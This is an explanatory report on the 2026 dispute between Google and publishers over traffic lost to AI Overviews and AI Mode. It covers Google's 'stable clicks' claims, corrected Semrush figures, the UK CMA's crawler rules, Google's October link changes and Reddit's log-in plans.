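# Google's reply to publishers who blame AI summaries for traffic losses, July to October 2026

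## How AI summaries appear in Google Search and how publishers' traffic is counted

For most of its history, Google Search answered questions mainly with links to other websites. Since 2024, Google has also put AI-written answers on the results page. Publishers (newspapers, magazines, reference sites, bloggers and other website owners) say that people who read those answers no longer click through to the sites the answers draw on. Google replies that it still sends the web a stable and very large number of clicks. The two sides often count different things, and neither has all of the other's data.

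### AI Overviews and AI Mode

An AI Overview is a short summary that Google's Gemini models write in reply to a search, with links to web pages that support it. Google began testing the idea as an optional experiment in May 2023 and launched it under its present name in the United States in May 2024 (Luis Rijo, *Explaining AI Overviews*, 2026). The summary appears above all the ordinary results, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), though paid ads sometimes appear above it.

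According to Google's guide for site owners, the model that writes an AI summary first generates a set of searches related to the one the person typed, which Google calls query fan-out. For someone asking how to fix a weedy lawn, these might include a search for the best herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The ordinary ranking systems fetch pages for these searches from the Search index, Google's stored record of the web, and the model writes its answer from those pages. The sources of a summary can therefore differ from the sites that rank highest for the original search. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the sites that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

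The position of source links in an AI summary depends on the device. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in spring 2025 a desktop browser showed up to three sources to the right of the text, with a "Show all" button for the rest, while a phone might show none until the user pressed "Show more". Summaries usually have more sources than a searcher first sees. Xu and colleagues expanded each of the 7,583 summaries they collected in March and April 2026 and found a median of eight sources.

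AI Mode, which followed in 2025, is closer to a chatbot. The user asks a question, gets a longer generated answer with links, and can ask follow-up questions. Google says AI Mode splits a question into subtopics and searches for all of them at once (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions*). Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches, according to Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, a report on the October 2026 results of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

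The two features have become less distinct. In May 2026 Google announced that a follow-up question typed under an AI Overview would take the user into AI Mode. Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google's AI search overhaul* identified this change as one of the most likely to affect publishers. By July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), was describing the two features in *Q2 2026 earnings call* as a single search experience.

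### What publishers give Google and what they get back

A publisher can earn money from a visit through display advertising, a subscription, or a commission when the reader buys a product through a link. Advertising matters most for digital publishers as a group, and in the study by Xu and colleagues, at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited carried it. The publisher earns none of this income if the person stays on Google's page.

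Under the older arrangement, publishers let Googlebot, the program Google uses to read web pages, copy their articles without charge. In return, Google listed each article with a headline and a line or two of text and sent readers to the publisher's site. Google also sold advertising on the results page. In January 2026 the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), consulted on new rules for Google. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) put Google's share of news and press publishers' online referrals at 37%, more than all other outside sources together. The figure is based on data from 13 responses and includes Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Google has objected to the CMA's method and considers the benefits the regulator calculated from the figure too high.

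Leaving the arrangement is costly because Googlebot collects pages for nearly everything at once: the ordinary listings, AI Overviews, AI Mode, the separate Gemini assistant and the development of the models themselves. A site can refuse a crawler through a small file called robots.txt, but Google's help pages have described AI as "integral to how Search functions", so a site that turned Googlebot away from the AI features turned it away from ordinary search as well. The other tools that publishers had at the start of 2026 were not much better:

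- A "noindex" tag removes a page from the AI features and from the ordinary results together.
- A "nosnippet" tag keeps a page's text out of AI summaries but also strips the descriptive text from its ordinary listing. Google's own research, which it published in 2019, found that showing less detail about publishers' pages in this way cut their traffic by 45%.
- A control named Google-Extended covers model training and the Gemini assistant, but not AI Overviews or AI Mode.

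The CMA concluded that publishers had "no realistic option but to allow their content to be crawled".

Several publishers and trade bodies argued that Google should have to run separate crawlers for search and for AI, so that a publisher could admit one and refuse the other. Google called this an extreme structural remedy. The CMA sided with Google on this in the final version of its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), dated June 3, reasoning that small extra costs for each site would add up across the whole index. It required Google to offer better controls instead, and Google has since given site owners an AI opt-out setting that keeps a site out of the AI features but leaves it in ordinary results.

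### Impressions, clicks and clicks per search

Site owners track their performance in Search Console, a free Google service that supplies most of the terms used in the dispute. An impression is counted each time a searcher sees a link to a site. Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* adds that for some kinds of result, the user must first scroll to the link or expand it. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky* (2025), AI Overviews work this way, so a source behind an unopened "Show more" button gets no impression, even though its text may have helped to form the answer. The same article notes that a search repeated a minute later can show different sources, so a publisher cannot reliably check by hand whether it appears.

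A click on a source inside an AI Overview or AI Mode counts like any other click. Click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions, although some studies divide by searches instead. The rate can fall even when a site loses no traffic from Search. For example, if a site's links start to appear in AI Overviews as well as in their usual places, its impressions may rise while its clicks stay level.

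Referral traffic means visits that begin with a click on a link from another site, here Google. A zero-click search ends without a click to an outside site, and such searches were common well before AI summaries. The audience-research company SparkToro put them at 49% of Google searches in 2019. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) gives 68.01% for the United States in the first four months of 2026, using data from the web-measurement firm Similarweb. SparkToro counts clicks on ads, YouTube and Google Maps as clicks, so the share of searches that send nobody to an independent website must be higher.

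The total number of clicks that Google sends out follows from two quantities:

clicks = searches × clicks per search

Total clicks can hold steady while clicks per search fall, if people search more. Suppose people make 1,000 searches and click 0.40 times per search, which gives 400 clicks. If the rate falls by a fifth, to 0.32, the same 1,000 searches give 320 clicks, and people would have to make 1,250 searches, or 25% more, to bring the total back to 400. The growth needed rises quickly as the rate falls further, and if the rate halves, people would have to search twice as much.

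Search Engine Roundtable, reporting the SparkToro study, gives 276 clicks to the open web for every 1,000 US searches, a lower rate than in the example. But Pichai said in October 2026 that the number of searches was growing at its fastest yearly rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

A person who searches twice and clicks once contributes half a click per search, so the rate in the equation can fall just because people rephrase their questions or ask follow-ups. SparkToro found that the share of searches leading to another search rose by 7.2 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, though the two years' figures come from different panels. The total also doesn't show which websites receive the clicks. The 400 clicks at the end of the example could go to different websites from the 400 at the start, so the total could stay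 the same even if a newspaper lost half its readers.

### Who can count what

Only Google can check the total, because only Google sees every search and click, as Search Engine Journal observed when SparkToro's figures came out. Google can also run experiments that randomly show AI Overviews to some users and not others. The CMA obtained the results of one such experiment, which measured how much clicks to publishers' sites fall when a summary appears, but it redacted the percentage from the document it published.

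A publisher's analytics software and server logs record visits from Google, but not searches in which someone read a summary without visiting the site. Google's Search Console gives a partial view of those searches by reporting impressions and clicks for the publisher's own pages. When Google added AI Mode data to Search Console, it combined them with the figures for ordinary search. As of January 2026, the CMA noted, Google did not tell publishers how often their work appeared in AI Overviews, and its terms of service barred them from automatically copying results pages to find out. Google's current guide, however, describes separate figures for the AI features.

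Everyone else has to estimate, and one method is to use a panel, a group of people who agree to let software record their browsing. Chapekis and colleagues used a panel of 900 US adults, who made 91,121 visits to Google results pages in March 2025. A panel shows what people do after a search, including when they do nothing, but it captures little of Google's traffic and misses some kinds of searches. For example, the Similarweb data behind SparkToro's figures cover searches in a browser but not in Google's own mobile app.

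Another method is to pool traffic records that websites volunteer. The search-marketing firm Ahrefs does this for over 75,000 sites. SparkToro calls that group "far from representative" because its members employ professional marketers to increase traffic. A third method is to send automated searches to Google and record the results, which shows how often summaries appear but not whether anyone clicks.

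### How often AI summaries appear, and how many people see them

Published estimates of how often Google shows an AI Overview range from about one search in seven to nearly all searches, mostly because researchers study different searches. Chapekis and colleagues found that 18% of their panel's searches in March 2025 produced one. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got an AI Overview for 13.7%. More than half of those searches concerned sports, where the rate was 9.8%. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 84.3% for those beginning with "how".

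The figures are higher for narrower sets of searches. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports summaries for 97.0% of 499 English test queries. Semrush, a marketing-software company, found them on 88% of the commercial search terms it tracks (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews now hit 88% of tracked commercial keywords, Semrush finds*). For product-review terms, the share rose from about 30% to 89% in twelve months.

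The share of searches that show an AI summary can also rise suddenly. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) tracked searches for brand names. AI Overviews appeared on about 27% of these searches for most of the month, reached 90.5% on September 27 and then stayed above 80%.

Outside estimates of how often AI Overviews appear across Google Search vary, but they have risen. The CMA wrote in January 2026 that AI Overviews showed on a minority of queries, and SparkToro later put them at more than 20% of searches. In July, Similarweb estimated that they appeared in 43% of search results, up from 15% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews' *Google 從「網路入口」變「終點站」，AI 搜尋繼續改變上網方式* (2026). A publisher's exposure depends more on its subjects than on these averages. Digiday noted in May that news was less exposed than other material, and Xu and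 colleagues found AI Overviews on 7.5% of trending searches about politics, 26.6% about health and 46.1% about hobbies and leisure.

By Google's count, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode more than 1 billion, though a monthly user may have encountered the feature only once that month. AI Mode accounted for 0.34% of US searches in SparkToro's data for January to April 2026, though Google said in May that AI Mode queries were more than doubling every quarter.

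## What publishers told The Wall Street Journal and how Google answered

On July 21, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that several large media companies were reconsidering how much of their content to let Google use. *Google Was a Lifeline for Publishers*, by Alexandra Bruell, named Reddit, USA Today, Politico, The Economist, People Inc. and Reuters. Online media companies complained that Google was no longer a reliable source of visitors, especially since it had expanded its AI features in recent months. Google replied in the same article that those features send websites billions of clicks every week. In October, Google made the links in AI summaries more prominent, but it published no figures on whether people click them more.

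### What the companies were considering

The six companies were weighing different steps. Only executives at USA Today Co. and People Inc. spoke on the record about blocking Google entirely. To do that, a publisher has to block Googlebot, and that removes its site from ordinary search results as well as AI summaries.

"It's time to take a stand and say enough is enough," said Mike Reed, the chief executive of USA Today Co. He was willing to turn off Google's access if search traffic kept falling, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, which gives the fullest account of the Journal's article. The company was already preparing to do without income from visitors sent by Google, and Adweek had reported on July 8 that it might leave Google's results within six to twelve months. USA Today Co. is also suing Google over advertising technology, alleging that monopoly conduct reduces the publisher's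 ad revenue.

Neil Vogel, the chief executive of People Inc., said that blocking Google entirely was "100% on the table", though the company was still letting Google read its sites in July. People Inc. owns brands including People, Better Homes & Gardens and Travel + Leisure. Google supplied 25% of the company's traffic in the first quarter of 2026, down from more than half two years earlier. The drop does not show how many visits the company lost, because Google's share also falls when other traffic grows, and People Inc. had been expanding its apps and its referrals from social media.

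Reuters was considering a narrower block of only its consumer news product. Reuters earns much of its revenue from other businesses, so it has less to lose from a fall in public visits than a publisher that depends on advertising. Its president, Paul Bascobert, said, "We are certainly looking at the economic trade-offs between search and AI summaries."

The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the discussions for its reporting on Politico and Reddit. Employees of Politico, which belongs to the German publisher Axel Springer, had talked about limiting how bots from Google and other companies access its free articles. One idea was a registration wall with a login that only a human could complete.

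Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access to its content for AI use. In 2024 it signed a deal, worth $60 million a year, that let Google train AI models on its users' posts. The deal was close to ending and the companies were negotiating a renewal, so Reddit had a reason to let Google know that it might refuse. PPC Land reports that Reddit earned $36 million from data licensing and $549 million from advertising in one quarter. Google's fee, at $15 million a quarter, is less than 3% of that total. If AI answers do reduce visits to Reddit, it has more to gain from protecting its advertising audience than from the fee.

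The Economist was the most cautious of the six. Josh Muncke, its vice president of generative AI, said the company had asked itself whether to leave Google and what would follow, but was not currently discussing leaving entirely. "Traffic can be choppy and declining, but traffic is still traffic," he said. Search Engine Roundtable's *Large Publishers Strongly Considering Blocking Google Search Completely* (2026) quotes this remark and others from the article.

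Time had chosen to work with the bots. "There are now two audiences," said Mark Howard, its chief operating officer. Time was writing text advertisements that ordinary readers never see, hoping that AI Overviews and chatbots would repeat the advertisers' messages in their answers.

### The Semrush figures and their correction

The Journal illustrated these complaints with Semrush data on US users' visits through unpaid Google results. The paper corrected some of the figures on July 22. The table shows the declines for the four sites in the article's text and the corrected chart's figures for two of them.

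| Site | June 2025 to June 2026, as first published | June 2025 to June 2026, corrected | Twelve-month averages, corrected chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today | nearly half | 18% | 28% |
| Politico | 23% | 20% | – |
| CNN | about 25% | 31% | – |
| Business Insider | more than 85% | 31% | 43% |

The correction changed Business Insider's figure the most, from a loss of nearly all its Google visitors to a loss of just under a third. CNN's corrected decline was larger than first reported. By then the original numbers had spread quickly. Search consultant Glenn Gabe's post of the original chart drew 28,000 views, and 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary, *谷歌与出版商关系生变* (2026), gives the original figures for all four sites.

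The chart also covered publishers that the text did not discuss. It showed declines of 44% for The Washington Post, 35% for Reuters, 27% for Time, 18% for the Journal and about 3% for People. The Guardian gained about 16% and the BBC about 15%. PPC Land had earlier reported a similar split in a study of 44 large US publishers, where total search traffic rose but the gains went mainly to institutional brands.

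The text and the chart can show different declines for the same site because the text compares a single month with the same month a year before, while the chart uses twelve-month averages, which smooth out months with unusually big news. USA Today and Business Insider have larger declines in the chart than in the text. If the chart compares one year's average with the previous year's, their losses must have been steeper earlier in the year than in June 2026.

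None of these figures separates the effect of AI summaries from other causes, such as shifts in public interest in news or changes to Google's rankings, which happen several times a year. The gains at the BBC and The Guardian show that a large news site could still grow in Google Search while AI Overviews were spreading, though both sites might have grown faster without them. The Semrush data do support the narrower claim that several of the companies considering leaving Google had lost a good deal of US search traffic within a year.

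### Google's reply in the article

Google's main claim was that its AI search features "send billions of clicks to the web every week", a figure it had begun using shortly before. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, reported on July 18 that Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, had given the weekly figure alongside the company's count of daily clicks, and that outsiders could not check either number. Search Engine Roundtable connected the weekly figure to a New York Times article on the danger that Google's AI search posed to the open web.

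Publishers could still be losing visits even if the figure is right, because it includes the clicks that AI features send out but not the clicks that people would have made on ordinary results if no summary had appeared. As an invented example, suppose 40 out of 100 people who see an ordinary results page click through to a website. Another 100 people see the same page with an AI summary, and 3 click a source in the summary while 20 click an ordinary result. The AI feature has sent 3 clicks to websites, but they have received 17 fewer visits in total than they did from the ordinary page.

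"Billions" of clicks a week is also less impressive relative to the size of Google's audience. AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users, so two billion clicks a week would be less than one per user, and five billion would be at most two.

Google also said that its AI features were meeting users' evolving needs. That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict anything the publishers said. A person who gets a good answer from a summary has no reason to visit the site that supplied the information.

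A spokesman added that the features "highlight links to the web and help creators and publishers grow their audiences". The accounts of the article give no example of a publisher whose audience grew this way and no count of new readers.

The spokesman's last point was that Google offers site owners "clear controls" over their content. This was the most direct answer to a complaint in the article, since the publishers' main practical objection was that one crawler served both AI answers and ordinary search. In July, however, the control that would have met this objection was still mostly a promise. Google had said in June that it would comply with the UK regulator's ruling and offer the AI opt-out, but it planned to test the setting in the UK before offering it elsewhere and gave no specific date for the wider release. American publishers therefore could not yet count on having the choice.

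Google's reply, as PPC Land and 凤凰网科技 report it, did not address several other complaints:

- It did not dispute or explain the falls in traffic at the named sites.
- It did not take up the argument that publishers now get too little in return for their articles. Google was paying more than 200 publishers for AI use of their content under a separate programme, but the spokesman's statement did not offer payment as an answer.
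- It did not say whether the clicks from AI features went to the kinds of sites that were complaining, or to others.

Google's executives have made a stronger claim elsewhere, that the total number of clicks is roughly steady. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Liz Reid, the head of Search, as calling total click volume "relatively stable", and Fox as telling the BBC that "the web is thriving". A stable total would mean that websites as a group had not lost visits, which the count of weekly clicks from AI features does not show.

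### Whether the publishers would really leave

By late July none of the publishers had blocked Google, and Digiday thought they probably never would. It recalled two confrontations from 2014. Axel Springer, which now owns Politico, restricted Google's access to its content, hoping to be paid for it, but its referral traffic collapsed and it gave in within two weeks. Spanish publishers tried to make Google pay for linking to their articles, and Google closed Google News in Spain.

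The decline in visits from Google has reduced the share of its traffic that People Inc. would lose by giving them up, from more than half in early 2024 to about a quarter two years later. A quarter is still a lot for a company that sells advertising, and the visits would disappear at once, while any payment from Google would have to be negotiated.

Research on a milder kind of blocking also suggests that publishers could lose more than they expect. PPC Land describes a study in which monthly visits fell by a persistent 23.1% at publishers that used robots.txt to block generative AI crawlers. The fall was 13.9% in data from a Comscore panel, which excludes bots. Another study, covering November 2022 to May 2024, found an average loss of about 7% and attributed it mainly to readers seeing the publishers' names less often in AI answers. These publishers still appeared in Google's ordinary results.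 A publisher that blocked Googlebot would lose that placement too, and no comparable study has measured how much traffic would go with it.

Blocking crawlers has become technically easier. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, set September 15, 2026 as the date it would start blocking AI training and agent crawlers by default on pages with ads. The default applies to new customers and still admits search crawlers, so it helps publishers keep their work out of model training but does not settle what to do about Googlebot.

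Publishers have had little success in court. Penske Media, which owns Variety and Rolling Stone, sued Google in September 2025, alleging that AI summaries used its reporting illegally and reduced its traffic. According to Abu-Fadel, by late October 2026 Judge Amit Mehta had dismissed antitrust claims from Penske and the education company Chegg and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers.

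### Google's link changes of October 15

Google did not change its basic position in the autumn, but it did change how AI summaries show their sources. On October 15 Hema Budaraju (2026), in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, announced clearer links and more context about sources in AI Mode and AI Overviews. Budaraju is a vice president of product management for Search. The announcement covered five changes, some of them still tests:

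- **Links within the text.** Google said it had made "continued and substantial increases" in these and would place them higher in answers more often. A reader who stops after the first few lines is then more likely to see one.
- **Official sites.** In a test, some answers open with a separate block holding one or two links to the most relevant official pages, with a note on why each is useful. Google described this as an extension of how it already treats searches for a particular website.
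- **News carousels.** The rows of timely articles that appear in some AI answers would reach more countries and languages, which Google did not name.
- **Links at the end of answers.** These would gain thumbnail images and, in Google's words, "a more clickable design". Li (2026), in *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*, identifies them as the "Dive Deeper" section.
- **Names on videos.** In AI Mode, Google began testing clickable creator and publisher names on video results. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, points out that these lead first to a profile page on Google, so a click on one does not send a visitor to the publisher's own site.

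The news carousels can also highlight Preferred Sources, a feature that lets people choose sites they want to see more often. It began in Google's Top Stories section, and Google added it to AI Overviews and AI Mode on May 27, 2026, as described in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*. In October Google said that the number of people using it had grown more than sevenfold since the start of the year. Google did not give the starting number, so the total is unknown.

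Google had already been making similar changes. In December 2025 it said it was adding more links inside AI Mode's answers and redesigning them. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced more changes on May 6, three weeks before the change to Preferred Sources.

### Evidence that the changes raise clicks

In its October announcement, Google gave no click-through data for the new placements, did not say how many answers contain links in the text, and did not explain how it would judge whether the changes had worked (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google adds more inline links across AI Search*). It also gave no forecast of extra clicks (InternetUA, 2026, *Google змінить пошукову видачу з ШІ після скарг видавців на падіння трафіку*). Google can presumably measure the effect of each design with its own experiments.

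The closest thing to evidence that publishers will gain traffic overall is a figure for Preferred Sources. According to 9to5Google, Google said in December 2025 that people who choose a preferred source click that site "twice as much on average". This is weak support because people choose sites they already like and may have been visiting them more often anyway. The extra clicks may also be ones that other publishers on the same page would have received. PPC Land concluded that the feature rewards publishers with loyal audiences, who are not necessarily the ones losing the most search traffic.

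More visible links would probably get more clicks than hidden ones, especially on phones, but the gain could be small compared with the loss that publishers attribute to the summaries. InternetUA observes that Google was changing the design and placement of links while keeping generated answers. The announcement does not indicate how much of the loss, if any, the new links would recover.

### How publishers and trade bodies responded

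Schwartz, who edits Search Engine Roundtable, answered Google on the day of the announcement. He commended the company for trying but said its efforts to drive clicks from AI answers seemed to keep failing. If Google wanted to show that the links worked, he wrote, it should add click figures to its reports on AI features for site owners. Google told him only that it was still working out which information would be most helpful and would "introduce additional metrics over time". Schwartz replied that clicks were the most helpful metric, which is also the main measure in Google's own advertising business.

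The Daily Mail and the product-review site Trusted Reviews were waiting for the same click data before they tried Google's AI opt-out, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*. Without that data, a publisher cannot tell how many visits from AI features it would lose by opting out. Google had until December 3 to give UK publishers the figures, and Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data*, reported on December 1 that they had begun to appear.

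Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that Google's AI Mode "does not drive traffic", Southern (2026) reported on October 30 in *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*. His remark and Google's claim of billions of weekly clicks could both be true, because Google's figure covers all its AI search features, and in early 2026 AI Mode handled a far smaller share of US searches than AI Overviews did. A feature can also send few clicks to one large site while sending many to others.

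Other statements from the industry in these months were complaints about AI search in general and did not respond to anything Google had just said or done:

- On August 5 Meredith Kopit Levien, the chief executive of The New York Times Company, told investors that the flow of readers from a few giant technology companies kept shrinking and that the company could not escape the effect. FACTA's *AIが幕を下ろすグーグルとの「共生」* (2026) notes that Kopit Levien did not name Google.
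- On October 8, a week before the link changes, Michelle Manafy of the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next wrote that "the evidence has moved beyond anecdotes". AI answers consistently reduce clicks, Manafy argued in *DCN InContext* (2026), and the visits that AI services send are far too few to replace them.

David Buttle, a media consultant, told the Journal in July that the loss of traffic was "existential for some categories of publishers". But in October, in *Google may buy publishers time*, Buttle (2026) expected Google to remain an important source of traffic for years and urged publishers to use that time to become less dependent on it.

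### Reddit's log-in plans

On October 29 Reddit said that it would move towards requiring visitors to log in, after twenty years of letting anyone browse the site freely. The homepage will stay open to people without an account, according to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026). Reddit said that search referrals were falling, and Huffman cited AI Overviews and AI Mode as causes.

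Reddit's search traffic may have fallen for other reasons too. In July, Gabe noted that Reddit was having trouble in Google's rankings just as its licensing deal came up for renewal. A site that ranks lower gets fewer clicks whether or not an AI summary appears above it, so Reddit's traffic figures do not show how much of the fall the summaries caused.

In July, Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access to its posts for AI use, whereas the log-in plan mainly affects people who visit the site. Huffman wants visitors from search to be able to see the post they clicked on, according to *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* (Rijo, 2026). Reddit would thus still accept visitors from Google but try to turn more of them into registered users, who can return without searching first.

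Reddit risks losing many of its logged-out visitors when it asks them to register. They made up 77.7 million of its 130.3 million daily users in the second quarter of 2026, or about 60%, and Reddit earns most of its money by showing ads to its users. Bell (2026) reported in *Reddit will force users to log in* that the company is starting with tests outside the United States.

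## Google's claim that total clicks are stable

Google's reply to the Journal repeated part of an argument its executives had been making since at least May 2025. They say that total clicks from Google to websites are steady, that the clicks are better than they used to be, and that some sites lose visitors because people's habits are changing. Google has not published the click counts behind these claims.

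### The total number of clicks

Liz Reid made the central claim on August 6, 2025, writing in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that "total organic click volume from Google Search to websites has been relatively stable" compared with a year earlier (Reid, 2025). Organic clicks are clicks on unpaid results, so the claim leaves out ads.

Reid gave no click count for either year. She also didn't say how large a change would still be "relatively stable", which Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* criticised. Similarweb estimated that search engines sent 12 billion visits to a group of 1,000 websites in June 2024 and 11.2 billion in June 2025, a 6.7% decline, Digiday reported. Google could fairly call that relatively stable, but a publisher that lost 6.7% of its search visitors would probably notice the difference in its advertising income.

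Reid did not break the total down by type of site or say whether it includes clicks to YouTube, which Google owns. Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, reported that critics say any stability mostly benefits large sites such as Reddit and YouTube.

The choice of years also weakens the claim. AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024, so Reid was comparing two periods that both had them, and Search Engine Roundtable asked how clicks compared with two or three years earlier. The comparison is still somewhat useful because AI Overviews spread quickly during the second period. According to Semrush data published by Digiday, they appeared on 6.5% of US desktop searches in January 2025 and about 20% in May. If they had caused a very large fall in total clicks, some of it should have appeared in Google's figures by August.

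Reid's statement cannot cover later events. In October 2026 Abu-Fadel still gave "relatively stable" as Google's position, but by then AI Mode had expanded worldwide and AI Overviews appeared on many more searches.

Google's claim that total clicks are stable is weaker than one it made in the early 2020s. In response to an earlier dispute over zero-click searches, Google wrote that the traffic it sent to the open web had increased every year since Search began.

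Google's statements also imply that clicks per search have fallen. Reid wrote in the same post that people were "searching more than ever", and Google told investors that total searches grew faster in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. If searches rise while total clicks stay the same, clicks per search fall, but Google's executives talk about total clicks.

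The CMA has seen some of Google's confidential data, and its *Consultation* (2026), published in January, said publishers faced "a decline in referrals back to their websites". The CMA uses "publishers" for anyone who puts content on the web, so its statement is hard to reconcile with Reid's. But the CMA gave no figure for the decline, and it may have been thinking mainly of the companies that had complained to it.

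### How a stable total can hide a loss

Google and the publishers can both be right about their own numbers. The table below adds news sites, whose share of all clicks drops from 10% to 6%, to the earlier invented example of 1,000 searches.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 1,000 | 1,250 | +25% |
| Clicks per search | 0.40 | 0.32 | −20% |
| Total clicks | 400 | 400 | 0% |
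| News sites' share of clicks | 10% | 6% | −4 points |
| Clicks to news sites | 40 | 24 | −40% |
| Clicks to all other sites | 360 | 376 | +4% |

Google would report stable total clicks, news publishers would report losing 40% of their visitors from Google, and both reports would be true. The other sites would hardly notice their gain, because the 16 extra clicks would be spread across many more visits.

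The example does not show why news sites lost their share. AI summaries might have answered the questions that used to bring people to news sites. Or the 250 extra searches might have been about shopping, while people grew less interested in the news.

A stable total also does not prove that websites lost no clicks to AI summaries. Suppose that without the summaries, people would have made all 1,250 searches and still clicked 0.40 times per search. Websites would then have received 500 clicks, so they lost 100 to the summaries. But if people made the extra 250 searches only because of the AI features, there would have been 400 clicks without those features, and websites as a group lost no clicks.

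Google takes the second view. Pichai told investors in July 2026 that AI Mode, like AI Overviews, was bringing "an incremental increase in Search queries overall", but he did not say how large the increase was. Google could estimate it with a randomized experiment, and publishing the result would do more to settle the dispute than another statement about total clicks.

Whether extra searches help websites also depends on the type of search. Visits to Google were only 0.8% higher in 2025 than in 2024 worldwide, and slightly lower in the United States, according to Similarweb figures in Graphite's *Debunking The Myth That Search Is Dying*. One visit can include many searches, so if searches grew much faster than visits, people must have searched more times per visit. They may have been asking follow-up questions, which do not necessarily give a website another chance to gain a reader.

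### Billions of clicks a week

On July 17, 2026, Nick Fox wrote on LinkedIn that Google was "sending billions of clicks to websites every week through AI features in Search alone". According to Southern, Fox was answering people who had asked whether AI in Search would stop everyone from clicking through to websites. The figure shows that people still click through, but not whether publishers are right that there are fewer clicks than before.

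Google would need to give at least two totals, counted the same way at different times, to show that clicks had risen or fallen. Southern found no previous click figure for the AI features in Google's blog posts or its executives' earlier statements. Pichai repeated the claim to investors on July 22 without making it more precise. Search Engine Roundtable noted that Google was not claiming to send websites more clicks than it used to.

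Even two totals for the AI features could be misleading, because AI Overviews produce more clicks when Google adds them to more searches. Similarweb estimates that the share of results pages with an AI Overview nearly tripled in a year. If each AI Overview sent out the same number of clicks as before, clicks from AI Overviews would nearly triple too, even if clicks on the ordinary results around them fell.

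The word "billions" also covers a wide range. Google said in March 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day. Two billion clicks a day would be roughly 15 for every 100 searches, and nine billion would be about 66. Clicks could therefore fall from nine billion a day to two billion, a loss of more than three-quarters, and Google could still truthfully say that it sends billions a day.

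For the same reason, nobody outside Google can calculate what share of its clicks comes from AI features. If "billions" means anything from two to nine billion in both of Google's claims, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 64%.

Google has also not said how the weekly total divides between AI Overviews and AI Mode. It told the CMA that separate figures would not accurately reflect how people use the features, because people move between them during a search. Publishers had asked the regulator for separate figures because they believe the two features send them visitors at different rates.

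### The quality of the clicks

Reid also wrote that average click quality had increased and that Google was sending "slightly more quality clicks to websites than a year ago". She defined quality clicks as those where people "don't quickly click back", because a person who stays is probably interested in the site. In her account, an AI answer outlines a subject, and those who then click want to learn more.

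The average could rise without websites gaining any interested readers. If 100 people click through to a website and 40 of them quickly go back to Google, 60% stay. If an AI summary had already answered the questions of 20 of those 40 people, the site would get 80 clicks and the same 60 people would stay. The share who stay would rise to 75%, but the site would have lost 20 visits. Some of those visits may have earned it money, since a page can show ads even to someone who soon leaves.

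Reid's claim that quality clicks rose slightly is stronger than the claim that total clicks were stable. If she is right, websites as a group did not lose interested readers in the year to August 2025. But she gave no figures, did not say how soon a return to Google's results counts as quick, and did not break the result down by type of site. A publisher can see that a visit was short, but usually can't tell from its own software whether the reader went back to Google's results or closed the page.

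Google's staff have also used other definitions of quality. On July 1, 2025, John Mueller, who speaks for Google to site owners, said that clicks from results pages with AI Overviews were of higher quality because people were likely to spend more time on the site. PPC Land, which quotes him, reports that Reid also mentioned a greater intention to buy that month. If a person reads for thirty seconds and then closes the browser without clicking back, the visit could be a quality click by Reid's August definition but a poor one by Mueller's. Mueller was also describing only clicks from pages with AI Overviews, while Reid was comparing all clicks with those of the year before. PPC Land also describes a randomized experiment that found no sign of better engagement.

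During the CMA's consultation, publishers asked for evidence of click quality, such as how deeply visitors engaged with a site and how often they bought something. Google answered that most publishers could already judge the quality of their visits by combining Search Console with their own analytics. It also objected that it would have to reveal its methods while its competitors would not. The CMA decided in June 2026 that the information Google was providing at the time was not enough.

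The CMA required Google to label visits from AI features so that publishers could identify them and judge them by their own standards. It did not order Google to publish its own quality scores, and it expected publishers to trust their own assessments more than Google's. A shop could use the labels to compare purchases, or a newspaper to compare subscriptions, but the labels cannot account for people who read a summary and never visited the site.

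### Changing habits

Google attributes the losses at particular sites to changes in what people want from the web. Reid wrote that people's habits were "shifting traffic to different sites". She said people increasingly clicked on forums, videos, podcasts and posts with first-hand perspectives, as well as in-depth reviews and thoughtful analysis.

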